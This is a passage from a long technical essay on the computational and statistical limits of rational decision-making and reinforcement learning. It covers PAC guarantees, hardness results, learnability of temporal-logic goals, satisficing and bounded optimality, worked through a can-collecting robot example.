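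In the second set, each security pays if the corresponding item belongs to the best selection for the traveller's bag. Nothing is random, and the investor has all the facts but must calculate the answer. Bossaerts and colleagues simulated an investor who started with a probability of 50% for each item, filled the bag at random 30 times, and adjusted the probabilities according to which items appeared in the best bag so far. The probabilities kept rising and falling, and after 30 attempts it was still unclear which securities would pay.

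There are only 82 ways to fill the bag so that no further item fits. Bossaerts and colleagues estimate about a 5% chance of finding the best one within 30 random attempts, but if each attempt has a 1 in 82 chance of finding it, the correct figure is about 31%. Their main point is still right, since listing all 82 is better than sampling at random.

But the simulation is weak evidence against Savage's theory, which doesn't prescribe random sampling. The rule for adjusting the probabilities also only loosely resembles Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The authors reply that Savage allows any initial beliefs, but this doesn't justify updating them arbitrarily. A better argument against Savage is that probability theory assumes an agent knows the logical consequences of what it knows. The weights and values imply which items are best, so an ideal agent would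 be certain of the answer from the start. The theory therefore can't represent an investor who is unsure only because the calculation is long.

Defenders of Savage's theory often say that it doesn't require people to perform the calculations, only to choose as if they did. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that anyone whose choices always match the solutions of an intractable problem must have solved it. This is a good objection to the claim that people maximise exactly in every situation, but it is less effective against the claim that they come close to maximising in the situations they usually face.

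### Which preferences are tractable

If exact maximisation is often too hard, one may ask which preferences an agent could maximise in a reasonable time. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) adds to the axioms of expected utility a requirement that choices be tractable. It proves that an agent who satisfies both the axioms and this requirement is indistinguishable from someone who uses a form of "choice bracketing", which means dividing a large decision into smaller ones and making them separately. The requirement excludes only behaviour that computer scientists think is fundamentally hard to compute, so the result relies on unproved conjectures.

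Maximising expected utility is intractable unless the utility function is separable in a strong sense. The simplest separable function is a sum with one term for each decision. A shopper with such a utility function, and enough money for everything, can decide which of 20 products to buy in 20 steps, by checking whether each is worth its price. If every product's worth depends on which of the others are in the basket, the shopper may have to compare more than a million baskets.

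Some ordinary preferences are not separable. A cautious person's utility might be the square root of their total wealth, like the earlier robot that values its hundredth can less than its first. Whether they should accept one gamble depends on what they could win or lose on all the others. With three gambles they can work through every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional gamble. Such preferences are common in economic models. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara proposes that economists should insist on tractable choices in their models as firmly as they insist on rational ones.

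Camara also shows that someone with limited computing power can be objectively better off using rules of thumb that would look irrational to an observer. To satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time, the cautious person would have to treat each gamble separately. A rule of thumb that partly accounts for how the gambles combine may serve their goal better, even though it sometimes leads to inconsistent choices. A financial adviser who corrected only the inconsistencies could leave such a client worse off.

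## Learning a solution when the rules are unknown

Value iteration found the robot's best policy because the engineer had supplied the probabilities. A robot that has to estimate them by searching can have an unlucky run and get them wrong, however carefully it calculates, so no learner can be certain of finding a good policy.

A learner can instead come with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The engineer picks a margin ε and a risk δ. After a stated number of observations, the learner returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the robot has at least a 95% chance of getting a policy worth 16.45 or more from a full battery. The number of observations the learner needs is called its sample complexity.

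In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) recommends PAC guarantees where mistakes have serious consequences, as in a clinical trial that cannot give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while an algorithm learns. But in its basic form, the guarantee covers only the final policy, not the treatment patients receive during learning.

### How many observations are enough

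The most convenient source of data is a simulator that the learner can put into any state to try any action. For a finite MDP with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Chi and colleagues report that the number of samples needed is of the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

The robot has five state-action pairs, so SA is 5. Its average rewards run from 0 to 2, so the engineer has to halve both the rewards and the margin to apply the formula, which lowers ε from 0.5 to 0.25. With γ = 0.9, the formula then gives 5/(0.001 × 0.0625) = 80,000 samples, before constants and logarithms.

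The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the margin requires four times as many observations. The discount factor matters even more. Most of the weight falls on about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 for the robot, and small errors in the probabilities add up over those steps. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the formula's result by 1,000.

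The simple procedure from the second section, which plans with the frequencies observed in the simulator, achieves this bound if it also makes a tiny random change to the rewards. Plain Q-learning needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples in the worst case, or about ten times as many for a discount factor of 0.9. This is partly because each update uses the largest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high.

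No learner can find a good policy for every MDP with far fewer samples than the formula gives, because for any number of states and actions, there is some MDP in which the best action is too hard to tell from the others. The robot's problem is much easier. Suppose the engineer knows that waiting and recharging always work, and records 30 searches at each battery level. The true chance of a successful search at low battery is 0.6, and the estimate would have to exceed the threshold of about 0.86 from the sensitivity test to change the best policy. After 60 searches instead of 80,000, the estimates would lead to the wrong policy only about 0.2% of the time. The estimated values of the policies would still be rough, but choosing the best policy doesn't require exact values.

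A robot in a real office may need more data than one in a simulator, because it has to drain its battery before it can learn about low batteries. A common remedy is to add a bonus to the estimated value of actions the robot has rarely tried, so that it explores them until the estimates improve. Data that someone else collected can be even less useful. If the records come from a robot that always waited, they contain no searches, and more records like these would not help a robot learn about searching.

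### Problems with too many states to visit

The formula grows with the number of states, which makes it useless for large problems. Thirty can-collecting robots, each with its own charging station, have 5³⁰ (about 9 × 10²⁰) combinations of a joint state and a joint action. A learner that treats each combination as unrelated to the others could never try them all.

A learner could succeed if it were given some information about the form of the value function, the rule that assigns a value to each state. Since these robots don't affect one another, the best value for the fleet is 16.95 times the number of robots with a high battery plus 15.25 times the number with a low one. A learner designed to use a weighted sum of these two counts has to find only two weights instead of a billion values. Theorists call such counts features and say that the value function is linear in them.

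The assumption has to be true, and it is hard to check. If the robots shared one charging station, two low batteries would cause more than twice as much trouble as one, and the two counts might no longer be enough. Steier warns that applying the guarantees for linear problems to arbitrary features from a neural network may give people misleading confidence. He suggests fitting the value function to data from a random policy and measuring how badly it violates the Bellman equation on fresh data. If the errors grow with the length of the task, the assumed form is probably wrong.

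### Enough data but no fast algorithm

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proves that a correct form may still not be enough, even under assumptions that favour the learner. Taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and only the reward may be random. There are two or three actions. The best value of every state, and of every action in every state, is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner may query any state and action, and only has to find a policy within 1/4 of the best value.

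Earlier researchers had shown that the number of samples needed for such problems grows no faster than a fixed power of d, however many states there are. Roughly speaking, the learner picks the most promising weights that fit its observations so far and tests the policy they imply. If the policy does worse than expected, the result rules out many other weights, so a few tests are enough. But finding the most promising weights before each test may take an enormous search.

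Kane and colleagues show that some such difficulty is unavoidable by turning a logical puzzle into a learning problem:

1. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The solver must say whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Here the puzzle comes with a promise that it has at most one solution.
2. Each state is an assignment. The environment shows the agent a clause that the assignment violates, and the three actions each flip one variable in that clause. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all false, for example, the clause might be "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". The solution satisfies this clause, so it must make at least one of the three true, and at least one flip brings the agent closer to the solution.
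3. The agent gets a large reward for reaching the solution. If it runs out of time, it gets a reward whose average is so small that a fast learner will almost certainly see only zeros.
4. The best value of a state depends on the time used and the number of variables that are still wrong. Kane and colleagues choose the rewards so that this value is a weighted sum of products of a few variables. Anyone can compute these products from the assignment, so they can serve as features. Only the weights depend on the solution.
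5. A program that wants to solve the puzzle can therefore play the part of the environment without knowing the solution. It flips variables, checks clauses and answers "zero" when time runs out. If a fast learner finds a good policy, following that policy leads to the solution.

A fast learner would thus give a fast randomised algorithm for puzzles with at most one solution. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1985 that such an algorithm would imply NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some randomised polynomial-time algorithm never answers "yes" wrongly and finds a true "yes" with at least a fixed probability. Most experts think NP is larger than RP, in which case no polynomial-time learner exists. The proof for two actions replaces each choice among three flips with two successive choices.

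The huge amount of computation used to train game-playing programs partly prompted the work of Kane and colleagues. OpenAI, for example, ran 128,000 processors for 180 days to train a program to play Dota 2. Kane and colleagues' theorem rules out a general method that is fast whenever the best values are linear. It concerns the hardest problems of this form, so it doesn't show that Dota 2 needs that many processors. Fast algorithms exist under stronger assumptions, for example when the best action in each state is clearly better than the others.

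One such assumption is that the values of all policies, not just the best one, are linear in the features. This allows a fast algorithm if the learner has a simulator. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, study the cases in between, where the values are linear for every policy in a given set and the learner must do nearly as well as the best policy in that set. They prove that this is NP-hard for a set of policies that always take the action with the highest score, where the score is a weighted sum of features. For policies that choose at random but favour high-scoring actions, they prove, under a stronger unproved assumption about 3-SAT, that the time needed grows almost exponentially in a power of d. Extending the linearity assumption from the best policy to a large family of policies may therefore still not allow a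 fast algorithm.

### Predicting well and exploring well

Many practical systems rely on neural networks that predict well, although no theory fully explains why. Their success raises the question of whether learning to act would be easy if prediction were easy.

*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) studies this question for "block MDPs". Suppose the robot sees its battery only through a camera pointed at an indicator lamp. The camera can produce millions of pictures, but each picture comes from only one of the two battery levels. The prediction task is to look at a picture and estimate a number that depends on the battery level, given many pictures labelled with noisy versions of that number. The exploration task is to find policies that reach each hidden state about as often as any policy can. In exploration, nobody labels the pictures, and what the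 robot sees depends on what it does.

For any fixed power of the problem's size, Golowich and colleagues can construct block MDPs in which the ratio of exploration time to prediction time is larger than that power. The proof relies on an assumption from cryptography about finding a secret set of positions in strings of binary digits. The learner sees random strings, each labeled by whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. If every label were correct, the learner could find the positions by solving linear equations. When almost half the labels are wrong, no fast method is known, and the assumption is that none exists. Golowich and colleagues also show that a perfect solver for the prediction task would not make learning for reward fast in every block MDP.

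In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) identify a prediction task that is enough for exploration. Given two pictures, the predictor estimates a number that depends on both hidden states, such as the probability that the second picture came one step after the first. Under a mild condition, a fast algorithm for either this task or exploration gives a fast algorithm for the other, so the two are about equally hard.

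If the learner can return to any picture it has already seen and try a different action from there, prediction from single pictures is enough. A simulator that can go back to earlier situations may therefore save computation as well as data. An office robot that has drained its battery cannot go back and try a different action.

By 2026 the theory was nearly complete for small MDPs with a simulator, where the best known method needs only the proved minimum number of samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For large problems, theorists know many conditions under which few samples are enough, but engineers can rarely check whether a problem meets them. Steier lists as open problems how to choose the right form from data and what happens to old records when the assumed form is slightly wrong. Rohatgi and Foster's classification covers block MDPs, but they found evidence that low-rank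 MDPs, a more general family, need a stronger predictor even when the learner can return to earlier states.

### Goals that no amount of data can secure

All these guarantees concern goals for which a small error in the probabilities has a small effect on the value. Some goals, such as "never run flat", lack this property.

Suppose that the real robot, unlike the one in the table, has a 0.001 chance of running flat during a search with a high battery. The probability that it never runs flat in a test of 1,000 such searches is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so an engineer could easily conclude that these searches are safe. But a robot that keeps searching forever will eventually run flat with probability 1, whereas the same policy would satisfy the goal with probability 1 if the true chance were zero. No finite test can distinguish a chance of zero from every possible small chance.

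The same mistake hardly matters for the discounted reward. Running flat changes a reward of 2 to −3, so a 0.001 chance of it per search lowers the policy's value by about 0.05 cans.

Engineers often write goals like "never let the battery run flat" in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". It can express tasks that are awkward to write as rewards. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a learner can offer a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee for an LTL goal in every finite environment if and only if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps always settle whether the agent has met the goal. "No flat battery in the first 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always avoid a flat battery" and "eventually reach the charger" do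 not.

The proof uses two environments that the agent can't tell apart until it first leaves its starting place. In the first, action A leads to the charger and action B leads into a locked room. Either action moves the agent with a small probability p per try, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second environment, A and B are swapped, so until the agent first moves, it can only guess which action leads to the charger. Always choosing that action eventually reaches the charger with probability 1, while always choosing the other never does.

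The chance of seeing nothing in N tries is (1 − p)ᴺ. To fail with probability at most δ, the learner therefore needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

tries. With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 tries if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know p, no number is large enough for all cases. Yang and colleagues show that every goal in the logic that no fixed number of steps can settle leads to the same problem in some pair of environments. They also ran several published algorithms on such environments, and the number of samples needed for reliable success kept rising as p fell.

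Their learner may return to the start at any time. The real robot is in a worse position, because it would have to run out of battery to learn that this can happen, and by then it would have failed at its goal.

Yang and colleagues sort the ways round the theorem into four groups, which for the robot would look like this:

| Change | What the engineer does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Set a deadline | Asks for no flat battery in the next 1,000 searches; 60,000 trouble-free tests would show with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 5% | Says nothing about later searches |
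| Assume a smallest chance | Assumes that any failure that can happen has a chance of at least 0.001 per search; 4,603 tests would then miss it only 1% of the time | The assumption may be wrong |
| Accept whatever margin the data allow | Asks the learner to report how far its policy may be from the best | The margin may be so wide that it excludes nothing |
| Change the meaning of the goal | Counts a late failure less than an early one | The robot pursues a different goal |

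Later work has followed two of these routes. In 2023, Rajeev Alur and colleagues changed the meaning of the goal by studying a discounted version of temporal logic, which removes the extreme sensitivity to small probabilities. In 2024, Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi gave a PAC algorithm for the original logic, but the number of samples it needs depends on how long a policy takes to settle into meeting the goal. An engineer therefore has to assume a limit on that time to know in advance how many samples are enough, much like assuming a smallest chance of failure. In the two environments above, that time grows without limit as p shrinks, so their result is consistent with the theorem.

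A deadline is sensible for most robots, because nobody needs them to work forever. It is less satisfactory for a nuclear waste store, where even a very distant failure may matter.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A learner can also fail on an ordinary goal if the true hypothesis is not among those it considers. Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses about searching with a low battery, that it succeeds half the time or 90% of the time, and the true figure is 75%. After 100 searches with 75 successes, a robot that started with even odds will favour the 90% hypothesis by about 47 to 1. More data will make it more confident, and after 1,000 searches it will be practically certain. It will then keep searching with a low battery, which is worth 13.07, instead of recharging, which is worth 15.25.

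Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. In this example the engineer can restore it by allowing every probability from 0 to 1. Realizability is much harder to achieve if the environment contains people, markets or other learning machines. A complete hypothesis about an office would have to predict the people in it, and one about the whole world would have to include the robot itself and everything it computes. An agent much smaller than its world cannot store such a hypothesis. The ideal agent AIXI avoids this problem only because it is incomputable, and it still assumes a computable environment, which could not contain another AIXI.

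*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob repeatedly play a game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class. Suppose the class contains only players who choose heads with a fixed probability. A good reply is to count the other player's choices and adapt, but a player who adapts doesn't have a fixed probability and so is outside the class. Adding such players to the class may require an even more complicated reply. The grain of truth problem is to find a general and natural class that contains good replies to all its members. Kosoy and Pathak regard it as open, despite progress with idealised agents.

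The usual alternative is an agnostic guarantee, which requires no assumptions about the environment and ensures only that the learner does nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. This works well for many prediction problems, but in reinforcement learning it usually requires too much data, because the learner's actions determine what it observes.

Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborators have proposed a different answer, called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe the environment only partially. For example, the robot can be right that a search with a low battery succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 without knowing how carpets, temperatures or colleagues change the exact figure from day to day. Formally, each such hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges an action by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set.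 For the robot the worst case is 0.5, so it should recharge.

Kosoy and Pathak apply this to "robust bandits", problems in which the learner repeatedly chooses an option and observes the result. Suppose the robot can work in one of two offices each day. One yields an average of 8 to 12 cans, and the other an average of 5 to 30. An adversary picks the actual average within each range and may change it daily. The best average the robot can guarantee is 8 cans a day, by always working in the first office. A learner that doesn't know the ranges is judged by how far its total falls short of 8 cans a day, even if it could have collected more on days when the adversary picked higher averages.

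The simplest learner tries one option for a block of rounds and averages the results. If the average falls outside the range its current estimate allows, it widens the estimate, then picks the option with the best worst case under the new one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its total shortfall over a million rounds is about 10,000. A better version reduces this to about 1,000 and runs in polynomial time. It requires the rewards and hypotheses to have a linear form, and the options and results to form ball-like regions. Several small generalisations are NP-hard, so here too, having enough data to learn does not guarantee that the computation is feasible.

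In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first working program of this kind. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the program records what they would have been worth, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. It had lower worst-case regret than standard learners, which is a modest success because it was designed to do well in the worst case. It handles only problems without states, so it could choose between the two offices but not manage the robot's battery.

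The approach still requires the learner's list to contain a true hypothesis, though that hypothesis can be incomplete. A vague hypothesis also gives a weak guarantee. If the second office actually yields 25 cans on most days, the cautious robot will stay in the first and collect about a third as many. The vaguest hypothesis, which allows anything, is certainly true but gives the robot no reason to prefer one action to another.

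### A question about learning that the axioms leave open

It may be impossible to prove whether a problem can be learned. *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, gives an example. "Undecidable" here means that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that the problem is learnable, which is different from its meaning in the earlier sections.

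A learner receives numbers drawn at random from an unknown distribution that is concentrated on finitely many points between 0 and 1. It must output a finite set that probably contains almost all of the probability. If the numbers were whole numbers from 0 upwards, it could output every whole number up to the largest it had received. After 99 draws, the chance that the next number is larger than all of them is at most 1%. This method fails for the numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive number.

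Whether some other rule works depends on how many numbers there are between 0 and 1. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinity is larger than that of the whole numbers but smaller than that of the numbers between 0 and 1. If it is true, one can arrange the numbers between 0 and 1 in an unusual order in which each has no more predecessors than there are whole numbers, and a two-stage version of the simple rule succeeds. If the infinity of numbers between 0 and 1 is large enough, no rule succeeds. The standard axioms of mathematics are consistent with both possibilities.

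Critics objected that this result is more about infinite sets than about learning. The mathematician K. P. Hart showed that the successful rule depends on a step that cannot be a Borel function, which excludes practically any rule that a mathematician could write down explicitly. Ben-David and colleagues themselves traced the problem to a definition that allows any function as a learner, even one that no algorithm can compute. Ben-David later worked on a theory that requires computable learners. The difficulty also disappears if the numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do in the robot's battery gauge, because the learner can then name all of them.

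## Settling for an answer that is good enough

The robot with the unreliable gauge has to act at every step, even if no one has found its best policy. When the best answer takes too long to compute, or no algorithm can find it, an engineer still has four choices.

| Choice | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| An approximation algorithm with a guarantee | The result reaches a stated fraction of the best value on every input | Many problems have no such algorithm |
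| A method that improves its answer while time lasts | Some answer is ready whenever the deadline comes | The answer may still be poor by then |
| A heuristic tested on typical cases | It is often fast and close to the best | It may fail on cases unlike the tested ones |
| A changed question | An easier problem may have an exact solution | The solution may not fit the original problem |

Combining these choices can help. In the school trip problem, dropping the requirement of whole numbers gave an unusable plan with half a bus. But no plan with whole vehicles can cost less than the best plan with fractions, which costs 750. A school with a plan for 820 therefore knows that it is paying at most 70 too much, even if it can't prove that 820 is the minimum.

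### Paying for a closer approximation

Suppose an office has a budget of 10 and can choose among three purchases. One costs 6 and is worth 60, and the other two each cost 5 and are worth 45. The obvious method from the traveller's packing problem, which takes the items with the highest ratio of value to cost first, picks the item worth 60 and leaves 4, too little to buy either of the others. Buying those two instead would have cost exactly 10 and been worth 90.

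The obvious method gets two-thirds of the best value here, but it can do far worse. With a budget of 1,000, it picks an item that costs 1 and is worth 2, which leaves too little to buy an item that costs 1,000 and is worth 1,000. The total value is then 2 instead of 1,000.

A simple repair is to compare the obvious method's selection with the most valuable single item that the office can afford, and to buy whichever is worth more. This always yields at least half the best possible value. Suppose the obvious method reaches the first item that it can't afford with the money left, and the shop sells that item in pieces. Spending the remaining money on a piece would use up the budget at the best available ratios, so no selection can be worth more than the earlier purchases plus that piece. The earlier purchases and the whole item are therefore together worth at least as much as the best selection,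 so one of the two is worth at least half as much. The repaired method does at least as well as either.

In the example, the upper limit is 60 + 4/5 × 45 = 96. The repair doesn't change the purchase, because the office has already bought the most valuable item. But the office now knows that it has at least 60/96, or 62.5%, of the best value, without finding the best selection.

An office that wants to get closer to the best value can do so by using more computing time. An exact method fills in a table with a column for every possible total value, recording the cheapest way to reach it. If the values are large numbers, the table is too wide. The office can then round every value down to a multiple of some unit and solve the rounded problem exactly. If there are n items and the most valuable is worth V, the unit is εV/n. Each item loses less than one unit, so a selection loses less than εV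 in total. The best selection is worth at least V, so the loss is less than a fraction ε of the best value.

With 100 items worth up to a billion each, the exact table could have 100 billion columns. If the office accepts a loss of 1%, it can count value in units of 100,000, and a million columns are enough. Halving the permitted loss doubles the table. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* calls such a method a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size and of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted loss as a fraction.

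### Problems that allow no such guarantee

NP-complete problems differ greatly in how well fast algorithms can approximate them. Some can be approximated as closely as desired, and others only up to a certain fraction of the optimum. For a third group, which includes planning for an agent that can't see the state, fast algorithms can't guarantee any fraction unless P = NP.

The proof turns a 3-SAT puzzle into an oral exam. An examiner goes through the clauses and names one variable at a time, and the agent answers "true" or "false". If the answer satisfies the clause, the examiner moves on to the next clause. If none of the three answers satisfies the clause, the exam ends and the agent earns nothing. An agent that gets through every clause earns 1.

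The agent observes only the name of the variable and has no memory, so it always gives the same answer for the same variable. Its policy therefore assigns true or false to each variable, and has value 1 if that assignment solves the puzzle and 0 otherwise. A policy with even 1% of the best value has to solve the puzzle whenever a solution exists, so a fast algorithm guaranteed to find such a policy would imply P = NP.

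A policy of average value is as hard to find as the best one. If one assignment in a billion solves the puzzle, the average value of all policies is one billionth, and only a policy that solves the puzzle does at least that well.

| Problem, with a limited number of steps | Guarantee that no fast algorithm can give | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| POMDP, policies without memory | Any fixed fraction of the best value | P = NP |
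| POMDP without signals | Any fixed fraction of the best value | P = NP |
| POMDP, all policies | An estimate within any fixed fraction of the best value | P = PSPACE |
| MDP described by features | A value within any fixed margin of the best | No exception |

A fixed margin, such as one can, is a stricter demand than it may sound, because an engineer can multiply all the rewards by 1,000 before running the algorithm. A one-can margin in the scaled problem is a thousandth of a can in the original.

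These results do not apply to some restricted problems. In 1996, Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko showed that planners can get within a fixed margin of the best chance of reaching a target if each signal leaves only a limited number of possible states.

### Guarantees for a single case

An engineer may still be able to say how good a particular answer is. One common heuristic for POMDPs is to work out the most likely state and act as if it were certain. For the robot with the gauge, this gives the earlier rule of always searching straight after a recharge or rescue and otherwise following the gauge. The rule is worth 15.34 from a full battery. The best policy for a perfect gauge is worth 16.95, and no policy for the unreliable gauge can beat that, so the heuristic achieves at least 90% of the best value possible with the unreliable gauge.

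Value iteration keeps improving its answer as long as it runs, and it comes with a similar check. If no value changed by more than d in the latest round, the current values are within γd/(1 − γ) of the true ones. In the robot's original problem, the largest change in the third round was about 1.36, so the values could still be wrong by as much as 12.2. The actual error was 12.0. After about 50 rounds the possible error is below 0.1, and the engineer can stop. The best policy had already appeared in the third round, but the engineer couldn't have known this from the bound.

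For large POMDPs, even such checks may be too slow or too loose to help, and the engineer then has to rely on testing.

### Simon's acceptable price

In a 1955 paper, Simon set out to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one whose information and computing power are realistic. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) describes his model, in which the agent considers only some of the available options and divides the outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. The dividing line is the agent's aspiration level. If the options come one at a time, the agent takes the first that reaches this level. Simon later called this "satisficing", using a Northumbrian word for "satisfy".

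His example is someone who sells a house to the first buyer who offers an acceptable price. Suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be any amount from 200,000 to 300,000, and each week of waiting costs 2,000.

| Acceptable price | Average wait | Average sale price | Left after the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 2 weeks | 275,000 | 271,000 |
| 280,000 | 5 weeks | 290,000 | 280,000 |
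| 295,000 | 20 weeks | 297,500 | 257,500 |

For these figures, the best rule is to accept any offer of at least 280,000, so a satisficer who sets that level does what an optimiser would. But calculating the level requires knowing the range of offers and the cost of waiting. Simon's sellers adjust it as they go, lowering it after a run of low bids and raising it if several offers come close. They need to know less, but a seller who starts at 295,000 may lose a lot of time before lowering the level enough.

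Satisficing can also shorten a search. In the middle game of chess, there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of 16 moves. Simon argued that a player who looks only for clearly satisfactory outcomes may need to examine fewer than 100.

When there are several criteria, the agent can set a minimum score for each instead of weighting them. Lisbon scored 8 for affordability and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scored 5 and 8. A traveller who requires at least 5 on both criteria can choose either city, but one who requires at least 6 can choose neither. Giarlotta and Petralia point out that the basic model does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one.

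### Is optimisation the special case?

Velupillai claims that optimisation is a special case of satisficing. He objects to economists who treat a satisficer as an optimiser with a handicap, such as limited memory.

Velupillai interprets satisficing as the problem of making each variable in a formula true or false so that every clause is satisfied. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause "x₁ or not x₂" becomes the inequality x₁ + (1 − x₂) ≥ 1. The formula then becomes an integer programming problem, in which the variables must be whole numbers. Integer programming is NP-complete, while linear programming, which allows fractions, can be solved in polynomial time. Velupillai compares the satisficer's problem to integer programming, which is harder and more general, and the optimiser's problem to linear programming.

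The comparison doesn't support his claim very well. Solving an integer program usually means finding a maximum or minimum too, so he is comparing two kinds of optimisation. Economists don't restrict rational agents to linear problems either.

Each task can also be turned into the other. An optimiser can satisfice by maximising a score of 1 for satisfactory outcomes and 0 for the rest, and a satisficer can optimise by changing the level that counts as satisfactory and asking again. The traveller's ten items are worth 836 in total, so ten questions of the form "Can a bag be worth at least K?" are enough to find the best value.

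Satisficing is also not always easier than optimizing, because the difficulty depends on what level counts as good enough. The office with the budget can easily find a selection worth at least half as much as the best one, but finding a policy of average value is NP-hard for the agent in the exam.

Velupillai's claim is more convincing when no best option exists. The agent described earlier that must wait until it is ready has no best policy, because it can always improve its chances by waiting longer. But waiting ten times is enough to meet an aspiration level of 99.9%. Satisficing also doesn't require ranking all outcomes.

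*Computable and Computational Complexity Theoretic Bases for Herbert Simon's Cognitive Behavioural Economics* (Velupillai and Kao, 2013) adds that optimising often takes more deliberation than people can manage, which makes satisficing the general criterion of decision makers. This is plausible as a claim about how often people satisfice, but it doesn't show that satisficing is the more general concept.

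### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian return to optimisation, but apply it to programs instead of acts. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run does better, on average, in the environments the agent will face. Time spent computing counts against a program because the environment changes in the meantime.

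Suppose the robot's processor can react only to the current reading of the unreliable gauge. With three actions and two readings, it can run nine deterministic programs. The best is "search on high, recharge on low", worth 14.57. This program sometimes recharges a battery it has just filled, because the gauge falsely reads "low". The second recharge is a mistake when considered alone, but the processor can't remember the first, and every other program it can run does worse overall.

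The best program depends on the machine. If the processor can generate random numbers, the robot can recharge on only half of the "low" readings, which raises the value to 14.90. If the processor can also store whether the robot has just come from a recharge or a rescue, the robot can follow the rule with a value of 15.34.

A machine with finitely many programs always has a bounded-optimal one, so the robot can always meet this standard, but the designer may find it very hard to identify the right program. With 40 possible readings, there are about 10¹⁹ programs of this simple kind, and the exam example shows that no fast algorithm can find a good one in every case unless P = NP. Russell and Subramanian identify a class of designs for which the search is efficient. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a program meets if it would match the best program when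 run on a machine faster by some constant factor.

They expected little disagreement with their claim that bounded optimality is desirable. They were less sure of their proposal to define artificial intelligence as the study of it, which they said "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

### Deciding how long to think

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from Savage, in which someone bets on a remote digit of π. His theory requires this person to compute the digit, because its value follows logically from what they already know. Computing it would be wasteful if it cost more than the prize.

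Suppose a correct guess wins 10 coins. A random guess is worth 1 coin on average, so computing the digit is worthwhile if it costs less than 9. But to apply this test, the person has to estimate that cost. Estimating takes thought too, so they have to decide how carefully to do it, and so on without end. Savage asked whether his theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and said he was inclined to believe this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

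One reply is metareasoning, which Russell and Eric Wefald developed around 1990. A program treats each further computation as an action, and continues as long as the expected benefit of the next one exceeds the loss from the time it takes. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 cans for each second it spends planning. The first second improves its plan by 1 can, the next by 0.5, and each later second by half as much as the one before. The fourth second adds 0.125 cans, which is more than the 0.1 lost, but the fifth would add only 0.0625, so the robot should stop after four.

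The robot's designer can measure these gains in trial runs and store them in a rough table, so the robot doesn't need to work them out while it plans. Under bounded optimality, this is acceptable because the designer compares complete programs, each with its own stopping rule, and no program has to prove that its rule is the best. The designer also has to stop looking for better programs at some point, without proof that it is the right time to stop. This is a sensible place to end the regress, but it doesn't supply the complete theory that Savage wanted.

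Resource-rational analysis, developed by the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, applies the same idea to people. The researcher specifies which mental operations are available and how much time and effort each takes, derives the strategy that best balances accuracy against time and effort, and compares it with what people do. For example, people who estimate a quantity often start from a number they have just heard and adjust it too little. If each adjustment takes time and helps less than the last, stopping early can be the best strategy. A researcher who can freely choose how much time and effort each operation takes could make almost any behaviour look optimal, so the theory needs predictions that could turn out to be wrong. One such prediction is that people will adjust more when errors have worse consequences and less when time is more valuable, and Lieder, Griffiths and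 colleagues found both effects.

Ian Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that the software underneath current AI agents has no way to represent the trade-off between a better answer and the resources needed to find it. An operating system can limit how much time and memory a program uses, but it doesn't represent the program's goal or what continuing would be worth. Foster sees some agents' runaway resource use as a symptom of this gap.

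### Strong programs and weak opponents

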